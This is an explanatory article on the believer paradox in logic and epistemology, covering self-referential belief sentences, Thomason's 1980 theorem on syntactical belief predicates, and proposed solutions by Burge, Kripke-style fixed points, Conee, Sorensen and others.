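# The believer paradox: what a rational agent can believe about a sentence that says it is not believed

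## What is the believer paradox?

The believer paradox is a problem in logic and epistemology about certain sentences that refer to themselves. The simplest example is "I do not believe this sentence". Anyone who believes it can work out that it is false, and anyone who does not can work out that it is true. Neither position seems stable for a rational thinker. Medieval logicians discussed close relatives of the problem, and philosophers took it up again in the late 1970s. In 1980 the logician Richmond Thomason used the same kind of sentence to prove a theorem about formal theories of belief.

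Let S be the sentence "I do not believe S", spoken by an agent called Alpha (the name used in Caie's *Paradox and Belief*, 2011). Suppose first that Alpha believes S. Then S is false. If Alpha notices that it believes S, it can work out that S is false, yet it still believes S. Now suppose that Alpha does not believe S. Then S is true. If Alpha notices that it does not believe S, it can work out that S is true and seems bound to believe it, which returns it to the first case.

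Both halves of the argument depend on Alpha noticing what it believes, which real people often fail to do. As Caie points out, most of us have beliefs that we would not find even after a thorough search, and some of our beliefs about our own beliefs are false. Caie regards these limits as "medical in nature, not metaphysical", meaning that nothing rules out an agent that is always right about whether it believes one particular sentence. The argument requires this self-knowledge only about S, so Alpha may know the rest of its mind no better than real people know theirs.

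### The general sentence

A second version concerns rational agents in general. Let R be the sentence "No rational agent believes R", and suppose that some rational agent does believe R. The agent notices that it believes R, and it takes itself to be rational, so it can see that a rational agent believes R, which makes R false. But a rational agent does not keep believing what it can see is false, so the supposition was wrong, and no rational agent believes R. That conclusion is R itself, so the reasoning amounts to a proof of R, and a rational agent that follows the proof ought to believe R.

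Unlike the argument for S, the argument for R assumes that the agent believes itself to be rational. A rational agent that doubts its own rationality might believe R, notice that it does, and conclude only that it is not fully rational. Those beliefs are consistent. R would be false in that case and the agent would be mistaken about itself, but it could not detect the mistake by examining its own beliefs, and an honest mistake need not be irrational. If such agents are possible, the first half of the proof fails. People who rightly think themselves less than fully rational can also believe R without any conflict, and they are right as long as no rational agent believes it.

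S and R also differ for a bystander. Someone watching Alpha can settle whether S is true by finding out whether Alpha believes it. If Alpha does not, the bystander can believe that S is true and be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* (2006) makes this point about the sentence "You do not believe this sentence". An outsider can use your opinion to work out whether the sentence is true, but you cannot. Philosophers would call you an anti-expert about it, someone whose opinion is reliably wrong. A rational bystander who knows that he or she is rational has no such outside position on R, because R is about every rational agent, including the bystander.

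*Mind and Paradox* goes further, and concludes from belief paradoxes such as B, "No one believes B", that no cognitive system can believe all truths and no falsehoods. S shows why, since an agent that believes its own S has a false belief, and one that doesn't misses a truth. This follows without any assumption about self-knowledge or rationality. The limit is fairly mild, because nobody expects a rational agent to believe every truth. The paradox proper arises when the agent can see that the sentence it doesn't believe is true.

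### The difference from the liar

S resembles the sentence in the liar paradox, "This sentence is not true". If the liar sentence is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true. This contradiction follows from ordinary logic and the principle that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes them. It doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, so avoiding it requires revising either the principle or the logic.

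With S, the two corresponding steps do not produce a contradiction. If Alpha believes S, S is false. If Alpha does not believe S, S is true, as it would be if Alpha were asleep or had never come across the sentence. *Two paradoxes of belief*, from Oxford University Press, observes that the principle about truth has no plausible counterpart for belief, because people often believe falsehoods and fail to believe truths. A contradiction appears only if we add assumptions about how well Alpha reasons, how consistent it is, and how much it knows about its own beliefs.

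The paradox of the knower lies between the two. Its sentence is "No one knows this very sentence". If someone knew it, it would be true, and then no one would know it. So no one knows it. But this argument proves the sentence, and a person who has proved something would normally count as knowing it. The argument relies on the fact that one can know only what is true. Beliefs can be false, so the argument about S has to rely on the agent's awareness of its own beliefs instead. Still, *A study of liar-like epistemic paradoxes* (2010) uses modal logic, the logic of expressions such as "necessarily" and "believes that", to identify a common basis for all these paradoxes, including the liar.

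### The concepts behind the argument

To state the assumptions exactly, logicians write B(φ) for "the agent believes φ", where φ stands for any sentence. B can be read as a belief predicate, which applies to the name of a sentence, as in "'Snow is white' is a sentence that Ann believes". It can also be read as a belief operator, which attaches directly to a sentence the way "not" does, as in "Ann believes that snow is white". The choice matters because a predicate can apply to the name of the sentence it occurs in, whereas an operator alone provides no way to build such a sentence. The artificial intelligence paper *Languages with Self-Reference II* (Perlis 1988) gives a practical reason for wanting self-reference: an intelligent reasoner should be able to represent to itself that it has a false belief.

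Banning the phrase "this sentence" would not rule out S. The diagonal lemma, a theorem of mathematical logic, guarantees that for each property a language with basic arithmetic can express, the language contains a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. The lemma relies on coding sentences as numbers, so that statements about numbers can also serve as statements about sentences. Kurt Gödel used the sentence it yields for the property of being unprovable in a given system in his incompleteness theorem. The lemma yields S when the property is not being believed by the agent.

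Four principles describe the agent.

- Closure: the agent believes what follows from its beliefs. If it believes that the library shuts on Mondays and that today is Monday, it believes that the library is shut today.
- Consistency: the agent does not believe both a sentence and its negation. It does not believe both that the train has left and that the train has not left.
- Positive introspection: if the agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ. If it believes that it is raining, it also believes that it has this belief.
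- Negative introspection: if the agent does not believe φ, it believes that it does not believe φ. If it has no belief that the neighbours are at home, it believes that it has none.

Closure in this strong form suits only an idealised notion of belief, in which an agent counts as believing whatever its views commit it to, including everything that it can prove. On that understanding the informal argument about S becomes a short derivation:

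1. By the diagonal lemma, S is provably equivalent to "the agent does not believe S", or ¬B(S) in symbols, where ¬ means "not".
2. The agent believes this equivalence, because it is provable. By closure, the agent believes S if and only if it believes ¬B(S).
3. Suppose that the agent does not believe S. By negative introspection it believes ¬B(S), and so by step 2 it believes S after all. The supposition contradicts itself, so the agent believes S.
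4. By step 2 again, the agent believes ¬B(S).
5. By positive introspection, the agent believes B(S). It now believes both a sentence and its negation, against consistency.

Giving up one of these principles does not necessarily remove the difficulty. Step 5, for instance, does not need positive introspection, because steps 1 to 3 prove that the agent believes S, and an agent that believes everything provable from these principles will also believe that it believes S. *Two paradoxes of belief* gives another derivation, which replaces negative introspection with its converse: if the agent believes that it does not believe φ, then it does not believe φ. If the agent believed S, then by step 2 it would believe that it did not, and by the new principle it would be right, which is impossible. This proves that the agent does not believe S. The agent believes whatever is provable, so it believes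 this too, and by step 2 it then believes S. This contradiction does not depend on consistency. An idealised agent of this kind therefore cannot always be right when it believes that it does not believe something.

How far the introspection principles hold for actual thinkers is open to dispute. *Moore's Paradox and the logic of belief* (2020) rejects positive introspection as a general law, using the example of Mary, who believes that it is raining but does not believe that she believes it. This description of Mary is consistent, because the belief that she believes it is raining is a further belief, which she may not have formed. The description sounds absurd only if Mary says it about herself.

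### Moore's sentence

That absurdity is a variant of a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore, whose example was "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I ...". The general form is "p, but I do not believe that p". Such a sentence may well be true, since people forget going to the cinema, but it is false if the speaker believes it. Williams (2007), in *Moore's Paradoxes and Iterated Belief*, explains why. Someone who believes the whole sentence believes both of its parts, including p, so the second part, "I do not believe that p", is false.

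Like Moore's sentence, S could be true, but Alpha's believing it makes it false. The two differ when the agent withholds belief. Declining to believe Moore's sentence does not make it true, since that still depends on whether Moore went to the pictures. If good evidence turns up that he went, the sensible response is to believe that he did, which makes Moore's sentence false and leaves no reason to believe it. A person can therefore rationally withhold belief from Moore's sentence. Withholding belief from S makes it true, and an agent aware of its own state then has a proof of it.

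In *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Yamada (2026) calls a sentence unbelievable if the principles that govern an agent's beliefs rule out every situation in which the agent believes it. In his models, an agent believes whatever holds in all the situations it considers possible. Moore's sentence is believable if the only requirement is consistency. Suppose p is false in one situation and true in a second, and in each the agent considers only the other possible. In the first situation, the agent believes p. It also believes that it does not believe p, because in the second situation it does not believe p. So it believes Moore's sentence and its beliefs are consistent, but it is wrong about whether it believes p. Positive introspection rules out this kind of error, and Moore's sentence is unbelievable if both consistency and positive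 introspection are required.

Yamada contrasts this with Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler's paradox from game theory, which involves two players, Ann and Bob. In this paradox, to assume something is to hold it as one's strongest belief. Consistency alone prevents Ann from believing that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. Yamada traces this obstacle, which does not depend on introspection, to a diagonal construction like the one in Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

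S shares features with both. It comes from a diagonal construction, but like Moore's sentence, it could be believed consistently by an agent without introspection, as long as the agent wrongly believed that it did not believe S. S even has the form that Yamada finds in all unbelievable sentences, since it is equivalent to "S, and the agent does not believe S". The diagonal construction adds the converse implication, that if the agent does not believe S, then S is true.

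### Origins and names

From the late twelfth century, medieval logicians wrote at length about paradoxes they called insolubles. Read and Spade note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Insolubles* that these logicians, unlike those of the twentieth century, seem to have felt no sense of crisis about them. Most insolubles were variants of the liar, but some concerned states of mind. In the early 1320s, Thomas Bradwardine discussed "You do not know this proposition", which is essentially the paradox of the knower.

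S is usually traced to the thirteenth in a series of sophisms, or puzzle sentences, by the fourteenth-century philosopher John Buridan. Modern accounts often simplify it to "You do not believe this sentence", but Buridan's own example, as listed at the Logic Museum, is about knowledge and doubt: "Socrates knows the proposition written on the wall to be doubtful to him". It is unstable in a similar way to S. If Socrates is in doubt about the proposition and knows that he is, then it is true, and he is in a position to see that it is true, which should end his doubt.

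Tyler Burge brought the problem into contemporary philosophy in *Buridan and Epistemic Paradox* (1978). In *Epistemic Paradox* (1984), he proposed to solve it by separating levels of belief. Earl Conee and Roy Sorensen wrote about sentences like S later in the 1980s. The problem has never had a settled name. Kroon calls it the paradox of "belief-instability" in *Rationality and epistemic paradox* (1993), and others call it the Buridan-Burge paradox. The name "believer paradox" follows the pattern of "the paradox of the knower".

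## What did Thomason prove, and do levels of language escape it?

Thomason's 1980 theorem applies to syntactical treatments of belief, which make belief a predicate of sentences. Thomason set out conditions that one might expect an ideal thinker to meet, and proved that an agent that meets them all believes every sentence, including contradictions.

A belief predicate is attractive because it can be combined with "some" and "all" to express general claims, whereas a belief operator attaches to one sentence at a time. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, lists beliefs that an artificial agent might need, such as "I believe that some of my beliefs are false" and "I believe that Alice knows more about the problem than I do". An agent can express these if its language has names for sentences and variables that range over them. With such a language, the agent can also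 express S.

Logicians derived contradictions about knowledge before they derived them about belief. *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge* (Gorbow 2025) states two of these earlier results. In 1960, David Kaplan and Richard Montague proved that a knowledge predicate leads to contradiction under three assumptions: whatever the agent knows is true, the agent knows each instance of that principle, and the agent knows whatever follows in arithmetic from something it knows. Montague's 1963 version assumes only that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows everything provable.

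Neither result applies directly to belief, because beliefs can be false. Thomason's proof assumes instead that the agent believes its own beliefs are true.

### The theorem

The agent in Thomason's theorem meets five conditions. Two are closure and positive introspection, and the other three are these:

- Logic: the agent believes every truth of logic.
- Arithmetic: the agent believes Robinson arithmetic, a short list of axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. It is much weaker than ordinary arithmetic but strong enough for the diagonal lemma.
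- Self-trust: for each φ, the agent believes "if I believe φ, then φ". It believes, for instance, that if it believes the bank is open, the bank is open.

Cross (2001), in *A Theorem Concerning Syntactical Treatments Of Nonidealized Belief*, states the result that, given the other conditions, an ideal believer with consistent beliefs cannot believe Robinson arithmetic. The proof below follows Bolander's line-by-line version. It uses the sentence S, which Robinson arithmetic proves equivalent to ¬B(S). The arrow means "if … then".

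1. B(B(S) → S), by self-trust.
2. B(S → ¬B(S)), because the agent believes arithmetic and what follows from it.
3. B(¬B(S)), by logic and closure from steps 1 and 2. The agent reasons that if it believed S, S would be true, and that if S were true, it would not believe S. So it does not believe S.
4. B(¬B(S) → S), from arithmetic again, using the other half of the equivalence.
5. B(S), by closure from steps 3 and 4.
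6. B(B(S)), by positive introspection from step 5.
7. B(ψ) for every sentence ψ, by logic and closure, because the beliefs in steps 3 and 6 contradict each other and everything follows from a contradiction.

At step 5 the agent believes S and also believes that it does not believe S. It is mistaken about itself, but its beliefs are not yet inconsistent. They become inconsistent at step 6, when the agent becomes aware that it believes S.

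Bolander's proof of Montague's theorem uses the same reasoning twice, once as an argument about the agent and once as an argument known to the agent. Thomason's theorem needs only the second argument, so it applies to belief, where we cannot assume that what the agent believes is true.

### Which condition should go?

Self-trust looks like the weakest of the five. Many sensible people think that some of their beliefs are false. The proof also uses a peculiar instance of self-trust, "if I believe S, then S". Since S says that I do not believe S, this amounts to "if I believe S, then I do not believe S", which is equivalent to "I do not believe S". An agent that saw this would have good reason to make an exception for S, however much it trusted its other beliefs.

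Without self-trust, an agent can satisfy the remaining conditions and have consistent beliefs. One example is an agent that believes exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It believes all logical truths and the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, and its beliefs are closed under logic. Whenever it believes φ, it also believes that it believes φ, because if φ is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, so is the statement that φ is provable there. For this agent, S is Gödel's unprovable sentence. The agent does not believe S, although S is true, and it does not believe that it lacks this belief.

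Positive introspection is also essential. An agent could believe exactly what would be true if it had no beliefs at all. It would believe that two and two make four, and also that it does not believe this. Self-trust would hold, because "if I believe φ, then φ" is true of a thinker with no beliefs. The agent's beliefs would be consistent, since they all describe one possible situation, and they would satisfy every condition except positive introspection. But the agent would avoid Thomason's conclusion only because, for each belief it has, it wrongly believes that it lacks that belief.

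Dropping self-trust does not help an agent that believes itself to be consistent. In *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test Paradox*, Ghari (2014) states a theorem called the "Believer Paradox", a name taken from the philosopher Paul Égré. The theorem assumes closure, positive introspection and consistency. It also assumes that the agent believes everything provable, including anything provable from these assumptions.

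Suppose such an agent believes S. By closure it believes that it does not believe S, and by positive introspection it believes that it does believe S. That violates consistency, so the agent does not believe S. But this argument is a proof of S, and the agent believes whatever is provable, so it does believe S. The agent whose beliefs are the theorems of Peano arithmetic avoids this contradiction too, because Peano arithmetic, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency.

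Égré's assumptions are harder to give up than general self-trust. An agent may doubt many of its beliefs and still think that it never believes both a sentence and its negation. Égré assumes no more self-trust than this, so the fault is harder to blame on overconfidence than it would be with Thomason's theorem alone.

### Being right about what one does not believe

In *Two paradoxes of belief*, Roy Cook derives a contradiction from S in two ways. The first assumes that an agent's beliefs about what it does not believe are perfectly reliable. The second assumes that the agent is fully aware of what it does not believe (negative introspection). Both also assume closure and belief in everything provable, but only the second needs consistency.

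An agent that believes every sentence shows the reason for the difference. There is no sentence it does not believe, so it trivially meets the requirement to be aware of what it does not believe. It also meets the awareness variant's other assumptions, except consistency. Reliability excludes it without any further assumption, because it believes that it does not believe S and is wrong. Thomason's theorem does not exclude it, because it meets all five of his conditions. That is why the theorem concludes that an agent meeting them believes everything, and not that no agent can meet them.

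Cook goes somewhat too far in concluding that nobody can have perfectly reliable beliefs, in this idealised sense, about what they do not believe. The argument assumes that the agent believes everything provable, and it counts conclusions that depend on the reliability principle as provable. The agent must therefore accept the principle as well as satisfy it. An agent that believes only the theorems of Peano arithmetic satisfies the principle without accepting it. It never wrongly believes that it does not believe something, because Peano arithmetic, if consistent, does not prove any sentence to be unprovable.

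The same goes for awareness. The agent that believes it has no beliefs is consistent, and whenever it does not believe something, it is aware that it does not. It avoids the contradiction because it does not accept that it has this awareness. Cook's assumptions therefore rule out an agent that is reliable or aware in these ways and can also work out what follows from that.

All of these agents are far better logicians than any person, but the problem does not seem to depend on that idealisation. Cross proves a result similar to Thomason's without assuming that belief is closed under logic or ideal in any other way. Rejecting closure is unlikely to be enough to avoid the problem, because even if an agent overlooks most of the consequences of its beliefs, we can define a second predicate, "follows from what the agent believes", which is closed under logic by definition.

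Suppose that the agent believes Robinson arithmetic, knows what it believes, and accepts, for each φ, that if φ follows from its beliefs then φ is true. Thomason's argument then applies to the predicate "follows from the agent's beliefs", and the agent's beliefs together imply a contradiction. An agent that is weak at logic may never notice the contradiction, and it need not believe it. This is less alarming than believing everything, but the agent's view of the world is still incoherent.

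### Replacing the predicate with an operator

Many researchers returned to belief operators, which cannot produce S on their own, because of Montague's and Thomason's results. Laan (2025) argues in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics* that the risk of paradox does not justify the resulting neglect of predicates.

The operator is safe only because the language around it is weak. Perlis showed that operators are no safer than predicates once the language can describe substitutions in its own sentences. Ghari obtains a similar result by adding fixed points to standard logics of belief operators. For each suitable pattern, a fixed point is a sentence equivalent to the pattern applied to that sentence. This addition makes the logic with closure, consistency and positive introspection inconsistent. Without the consistency principle, the logic remains consistent, as one would expect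 from the example of Peano arithmetic.

The paradox also arises if people believe propositions, the contents that sentences express, rather than sentences themselves. Caie constructs a version from a sentence labelled (∗), "Alpha doesn't believe the proposition expressed by (∗)". The proposition that (∗) expresses is that Alpha doesn't believe that very proposition, so the argument no longer depends on Alpha inferring one belief from another.

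### Burge's levels

In 1984, Tyler Burge proposed allowing sentences like S and changing the account of what happens when someone reflects on them. To believe a sentence is to take it to be true, and Burge held that evaluative terms such as "true" depend on context, roughly as "here" and "now" do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes this appeal to context as part of his treatment of paradoxes about truth. On his account, each use of "true" belongs to a level, and a person assessing an earlier thought uses the word at a higher level.

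If numbers mark the levels, S becomes "I do not believe that S is true₀". On Burge's view, nobody can use a thought to evaluate that same thought, so Alpha cannot assess S at level 0 and does not believe that S is true₀. What S states is therefore correct. When Alpha notices this, it is reflecting on S from outside, and it concludes that S is true₁. That belief does not make S false, because S concerns only belief at level 0. The original argument went wrong at the step from "Alpha has now come to believe S" to "so S is false".

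Subscripts on belief also block Thomason's proof. Let B₀ be belief at the lowest level, let B₁ be the beliefs the agent forms when it reflects on its B₀ beliefs, and let S be equivalent to ¬B₀(S). Self-trust and closure still lead to B₁(¬B₀(S)) and then to B₁(S). Positive introspection adds the level-2 belief that B₁(S). B₁(S) does not conflict with ¬B₀(S), and the agent can be right about both.

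S as first stated contains the word "believe" but no word for truth, so Burge's solution requires that belief itself involves evaluation at a level. People do not seem to notice any such levels when they say what they believe. The paradox also returns if the sentence "I do not believe this sentence at any level" makes sense. A defender has to deny that anyone can speak of all levels at once, yet the theory itself appears to do so. The usual defence is that the theory offers a pattern to apply one level at a time, not a single statement about every level.

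Burge's solution depends on his claim that a thought cannot be evaluated circularly, which keeps Alpha from assessing S at level 0. The philosopher Byeong Lee argues that people can evaluate a belief this way, and ordinary cases suggest the same. Someone who thinks "all my beliefs could be mistaken" seems to include that belief among the rest. If circular evaluation is possible, Alpha can ask whether S is true at S's own level, and the original argument applies again there. Burge could reply that the general belief covers only other beliefs, or that it moves up a level when it covers itself, but he would need a reason for this other than that it helps avoid the paradox.

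### One belief predicate without levels

A fixed hierarchy has another problem, which Saul Kripke pointed out for truth in 1975. Suppose Ann believes most of Bob's beliefs about her are false, and Bob believes most of Ann's beliefs about him are false. Each belief concerns the other, so each would have to be at a higher level than the other. Burge's levels are more flexible because context sets them. Kripke instead avoided levels inside the language and used a single truth predicate that leaves some sentences without a truth value.

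Kripke's construction assigns truth values in stages, first to sentences that do not mention truth, such as "Snow is white", then to sentences that call those true or false, then to sentences about those sentences, and so on until a further stage would change nothing. Logicians call the result a fixed point. The liar sentence never receives a value, because it would need to have one already. Schuster (2025), in *The fixed points of belief and knowledge*, adapts the construction to predicates for truth, belief and knowledge together. On this approach, neither S nor "Alpha believes S" has a truth value. The paradox depends on the assumption that Alpha either believes S or does not, but neither is true in this theory.

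This approach gives up part of classical logic. *Modal definability in Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) makes explicit that, in Kripke's theory, a sentence of the form "φ or not φ" is true only if φ or its negation is true. "Either Alpha believes S or it does not" is therefore not true. This is harder to accept for belief than for truth, since whether a thinker believes something looks like an ordinary fact about its mind. Caie leaves open whether the liar paradox should make us give up classical logic, but argues that anyone who does should allow similar failures in claims about what an agent believes.

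On Kripke's usual treatment of "if", even the sentence "if Alpha believes S, then Alpha believes S" has no truth value, so the belief principles of positive introspection and self-trust cannot hold for S either. The theory is also awkward to state. Someone who accepts it will want to say that it is not true that Alpha believes S. In everyday English, that means Alpha does not believe S, which is S itself, and the theory does not count S as true.

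Gorbow keeps classical logic and a single belief predicate but gives up some of the principles. In Gorbow's system, agents' beliefs are closed under logic and include everything the system proves. The axioms do not require self-trust, positive introspection or consistency, so Thomason's and Égré's arguments do not apply. Gorbow also uses self-reference to define common belief, in which everyone believes φ, everyone believes that everyone believes φ, and so on without end.

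For knowledge, Gorbow replaces "if the agent knows φ, then φ" with "if the agent knows φ, then φ is true". The second version uses a separate truth predicate, and the system does not always allow the step from "φ is true" to φ. This blocks the contradictions that Kaplan and Montague found. For belief, the system is consistent because its assumptions about believers are weaker than Thomason's, which leaves open whether a fully rational agent should also trust itself or know what it believes.

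To solve the paradox, Lee accepts the circularity that Burge rejected. Lee (1998), in *The paradox of belief instability and a revision theory of belief*, argues that the notion of belief in the paradox is defined circularly, and applies to it a method that Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap developed for truth. The method starts with a guess about what the agent believes, works out what follows, and uses the result to revise the guess. If the first guess is that Alpha believes S, then S is false, and the revised guess is that Alpha does not believe it. S is then true, so the next guess is that Alpha believes it again. The guesses alternate forever, but they never contradict each other, because each belongs to a different stage.

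The liar paradox rests on a principle about truth that also makes a circular definition of truth plausible. Lee admits that belief has no counterpart to this principle and proposes a separate schema for belief to fill the gap. An ordinary person can fail to believe S and stay that way, so the schema would have to describe a thinker that comes to believe every truth about S. Even for such a thinker, the alternating verdicts reproduce Alpha's predicament but do not settle which attitude to S would be rational.

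## What should a rational agent believe about the sentence?

Thomason's conditions describe the beliefs of an ideal thinker. A norm of rationality is a rule about what an agent ought to believe, and an agent can break it. Caie presents the believer paradox as a conflict between norms, and the agent in this version needs much less logical skill than Thomason's. Alpha always knows whether it believes S, and it knows that S is true exactly when it does not believe S. Three norms apply to it:

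- Evidence: if an agent's evidence makes a claim certain, the agent ought to believe it.
- Consistency: an agent ought not to believe both a claim and its negation.
- Possibility: an agent that has done nothing irrational so far can always go on meeting the demands of rationality.

Suppose Alpha does not believe S. It knows this, and it knows that S is true in that case. Its evidence makes S certain, so by the evidence norm it ought to believe S. Now suppose Alpha does believe S. It knows this too, so its evidence makes it certain that S is false. It ought to believe that S is false, so by the consistency norm it ought not to believe S. Alpha breaks a norm in both cases, even though it has only learned a theorem and kept track of one of its own beliefs, neither of which is a fault. This contradicts the possibility norm.

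Switching between belief and disbelief does not help Alpha, because the norms apply at every moment. Weakening the evidence norm does not help either. Caie notes that the puzzle returns if some level of evidence short of certainty is enough to require belief, and he constructs a similar conflict for credences. Unless we deny that Alpha either believes S or does not, or separate levels of belief as Burge does, we have to give up one of the norms or find something wrong with Alpha.

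Most replies do not challenge the consistency norm. The best-known reason for tolerating inconsistent beliefs is the preface paradox, in which an author believes each claim in a book but also believes the book contains a mistake. Both attitudes can be reasonable. If a book makes 300 independent claims and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 5 per cent. But as Caie points out, this gives no reason to believe both a claim and its negation. Evidence for one counts equally against the other, so it cannot make both likely.

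### Leaving an evident truth unbelieved

Earl Conee gives up the evidence norm. In an example that David Christensen adapted from Conee, a neurologist knows of a device that makes people believe that their brains are in a certain state exactly when their brains are not in it. Someone then puts the device on her head and switches it on. According to Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, Conee advises her to suspend judgment about the claim that her brain is in that state. She then knows that she does not believe the claim, and that it is true if she does not believe it. Conee allows her to stop there without concluding that the claim is true. By the same reasoning, S would be evident to Alpha, but Alpha could not rationally accept it.

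Roy Sorensen thought this set the standard of rationality too low. He argued that an agent who grasps that its own beliefs entail a conclusion by the simplest of inferences has about as clear a reason to believe it as evidence can provide. He also held that a fully attentive and rational thinker who accepts both premises thereby accepts the conclusion.

Conee's exception is less arbitrary than it sounds. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off, can conclude that the match is off and still believe both premises. But if Alpha infers S from "I do not believe S", the premise becomes false as soon as Alpha draws the conclusion. Caie formulates a norm that captures this difference, on which an agent ought to believe a claim if the agent's evidence, together with the supposition that the agent believes the claim, would make it certain. Ordinary evidence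 usually meets this condition, but Alpha's evidence for S does not, because S is false if Alpha believes it.

Caie nevertheless thinks Conee's reply misses the source of the problem, because the version of the paradox about propositions needs no evidence norm. In this version, ρ is the proposition that Alpha does not believe ρ. As before, Alpha is always aware of whether it believes ρ.

1. Suppose that Alpha does not believe ρ.
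2. Alpha is aware of this, so it believes that it does not believe ρ.
3. The proposition that Alpha does not believe ρ is ρ itself. So Alpha believes ρ, which contradicts step 1. Alpha must therefore believe ρ.
4. Alpha is aware of that too, so it believes that it believes ρ.
5. But in believing ρ, it also believes that it does not believe ρ. It believes a proposition and its negation.

Alpha draws no inference here that Conee could excuse it from drawing, so the conflict is now between the consistency and possibility norms alone.

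A sentence can express a proposition even if it is about the proposition it expresses, so this kind of self-reference alone does not show that there is no such proposition as ρ. Caie gives the example of a blackboard whose only sentence says that whatever the sentence on that blackboard expresses is not true. John wrongly thinks that the board reads "2 + 2 = 5", so he believes that what the sentence on the board expresses is not true. His belief has a content, and the sentence on the board expresses that content.

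The philosopher Nick Leonard has a different reservation, which is that Caie simply stipulates that Alpha is aware of its attitude to ρ. Leonard compares Alpha to an agent built to believe both a claim and its negation whenever its evidence entails the claim. That agent is bound to be inconsistent, but only because of how it is built, so we can't learn anything about the consistency norm from it. Leonard argues that the case of ρ is a problem for rationality only if we add a norm of introspection, under which an agent with extremely good reason to think that it has or lacks a belief ought to think so.

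This seems right, and it gives Conee a possible reply. The norm of introspection is a special case of the evidence norm, and Conee could make the same exception to it. If Alpha believes that it does not believe ρ, that belief is false. So a modified norm would allow an agent not to believe ρ and to form no view about whether it believes ρ. Alpha cannot do this, because its awareness of its own beliefs is automatic, but a rational agent without automatic awareness could. However, that agent would have to overlook a plain fact about its own mind, and Leonard takes Conee to accept the norm that forbids this.

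### Refusing to be an anti-expert

Sorensen's approach begins with the epistemic blindspot, which Sorensen (1982), in *Moore's Problem and the Prediction Paradox*, defined roughly as a consistent proposition that certain people cannot know at certain times. Sorensen's later entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the idea to rational belief. For example, you can rationally believe that polar bears have black skin and that I do not believe they do, but I cannot rationally believe both. Because their blindspots differ, two ideal reasoners with the same impersonal evidence may disagree.

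A person's blindspots also change with time. On Sunday I can believe that 18-36-14 opens my locker and that I will not believe this on Friday. On Friday, if I know what day it is, I can no longer rationally believe both. A person can also rationally believe that one of several blindspots is true without being able to rationally believe any particular one. For example, someone with no opinion about whether the number of stars is even or odd can believe that it is one or the other and that, whichever it is, they do not believe it.

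S is a blindspot for Alpha, so Alpha can miss this truth without a defect in its reasoning. But the conflict remains, because withholding belief from S gives Alpha a proof of S, which does not happen with Moore's sentence.

To block that proof, Sorensen holds that a rational agent should refuse to regard itself as an anti-expert. However good the device's record, the neurologist should conclude that it is faulty this time, or that the trials were misleading. We are willing to revise a great many background beliefs before we accept a contradiction, and Sorensen thinks that we should go equally far to avoid positions that we could not consistently accept. As Raleigh notes, he still lets an agent believe that it might be an anti-expert, and become somewhat more confident that it is, as long as it never fully believes this.

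Caie calls this "ostrich rationality" because it requires an agent to ignore its evidence. In the case of the device, Sorensen can point to something open to doubt, such as the machine's calibration. Nothing similar is open to doubt with S, because the claim that S is true exactly when Alpha does not believe it follows from what S means, or from the diagonal lemma. An agent that refuses to believe this claim is refusing to believe a theorem. The refusal would not help with ρ anyway, because that argument never assumes that Alpha believes itself to be an anti-expert.

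Raleigh offers a further case that does not depend on a strange sentence. Selma considers judging "I am not in this total mental state", where "this" refers to everything in her mind at that moment, including the judgment itself. If she makes the judgment, it is false, just as "I am not this tall" is false when said with a hand on top of one's head. If she does not make it, she is not in the state it would have picked out, so the proposition she would have believed is true. Selma can work this out by reflection, without evidence from devices or predictors.

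Selma cannot escape by first changing her mind about something else. She may then be able to truly believe the proposition that troubled her, but her new state of mind gives rise to another with the same defect. Raleigh compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, where adding an unprovable truth to a system's axioms only produces a new unprovable truth. If Selma declined to recognise her situation, she would be ignoring an obvious deduction, which Sorensen criticised Conee for permitting. Raleigh's case therefore undermines the general policy of refusal. Her predicament is fairly mild, though, since a moment later she can safely believe that she was not in that state before.

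### Unavoidable irrationality

If Conee's and Sorensen's replies fail, Alpha may be in a rational dilemma, in which it goes wrong whatever it does. Graham Priest accepts that there are such dilemmas. One of his arguments concerns the claim "It is irrational to believe this claim". If you believe it, you believe something that you regard as irrational to believe, which is irrational. So it is irrational to believe the claim, and you ought not to believe it. But you have shown that the claim is true, so you ought to believe it. In *A paradox of rejection*, Brouwer (2014) traces this argument to Greg Littman.

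Like R, this claim is about what is rational for anyone. The argument does not require you to be good at detecting your own beliefs, but it does assume that you should not believe what you think it is irrational to believe. Some philosophers reject such norms. Hughes, in *Epistemic Dilemmas*, describes a pilot who correctly calculates that she has enough fuel and then hears over the radio that lack of oxygen has probably impaired her reasoning. On one view, she should stick to her calculation even though she has good reason to think that is irrational. Someone who holds this view could deny that believing Priest's claim must be irrational, and the proof of the claim would then fail.

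"You ought to believe the claim" and "you ought not to believe the claim" could both be true even though nobody can do both, so a dilemma is not yet a contradiction. Hughes shows that deriving a contradiction requires two more principles: whatever you ought to do is permitted, and if something is permitted, it is false that you ought not to do it. It would then be both true and false that you ought not to believe the claim. Defenders of dilemmas usually reject the first principle, since it comes close to assuming that there are no dilemmas.

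Priest has less reason to resist because he is a dialetheist, someone who holds that some contradictions are true, and Brouwer reads him as accepting true contradictions about what is rational. In *Rational Belief*, Priest (2006) also argues that rational considerations may require a person to believe a contradiction. That would undermine the consistency norm as well, but it does not settle what Alpha should do about S. If Alpha believes S, then S is false, and nothing in the case so far suggests that it is also true.

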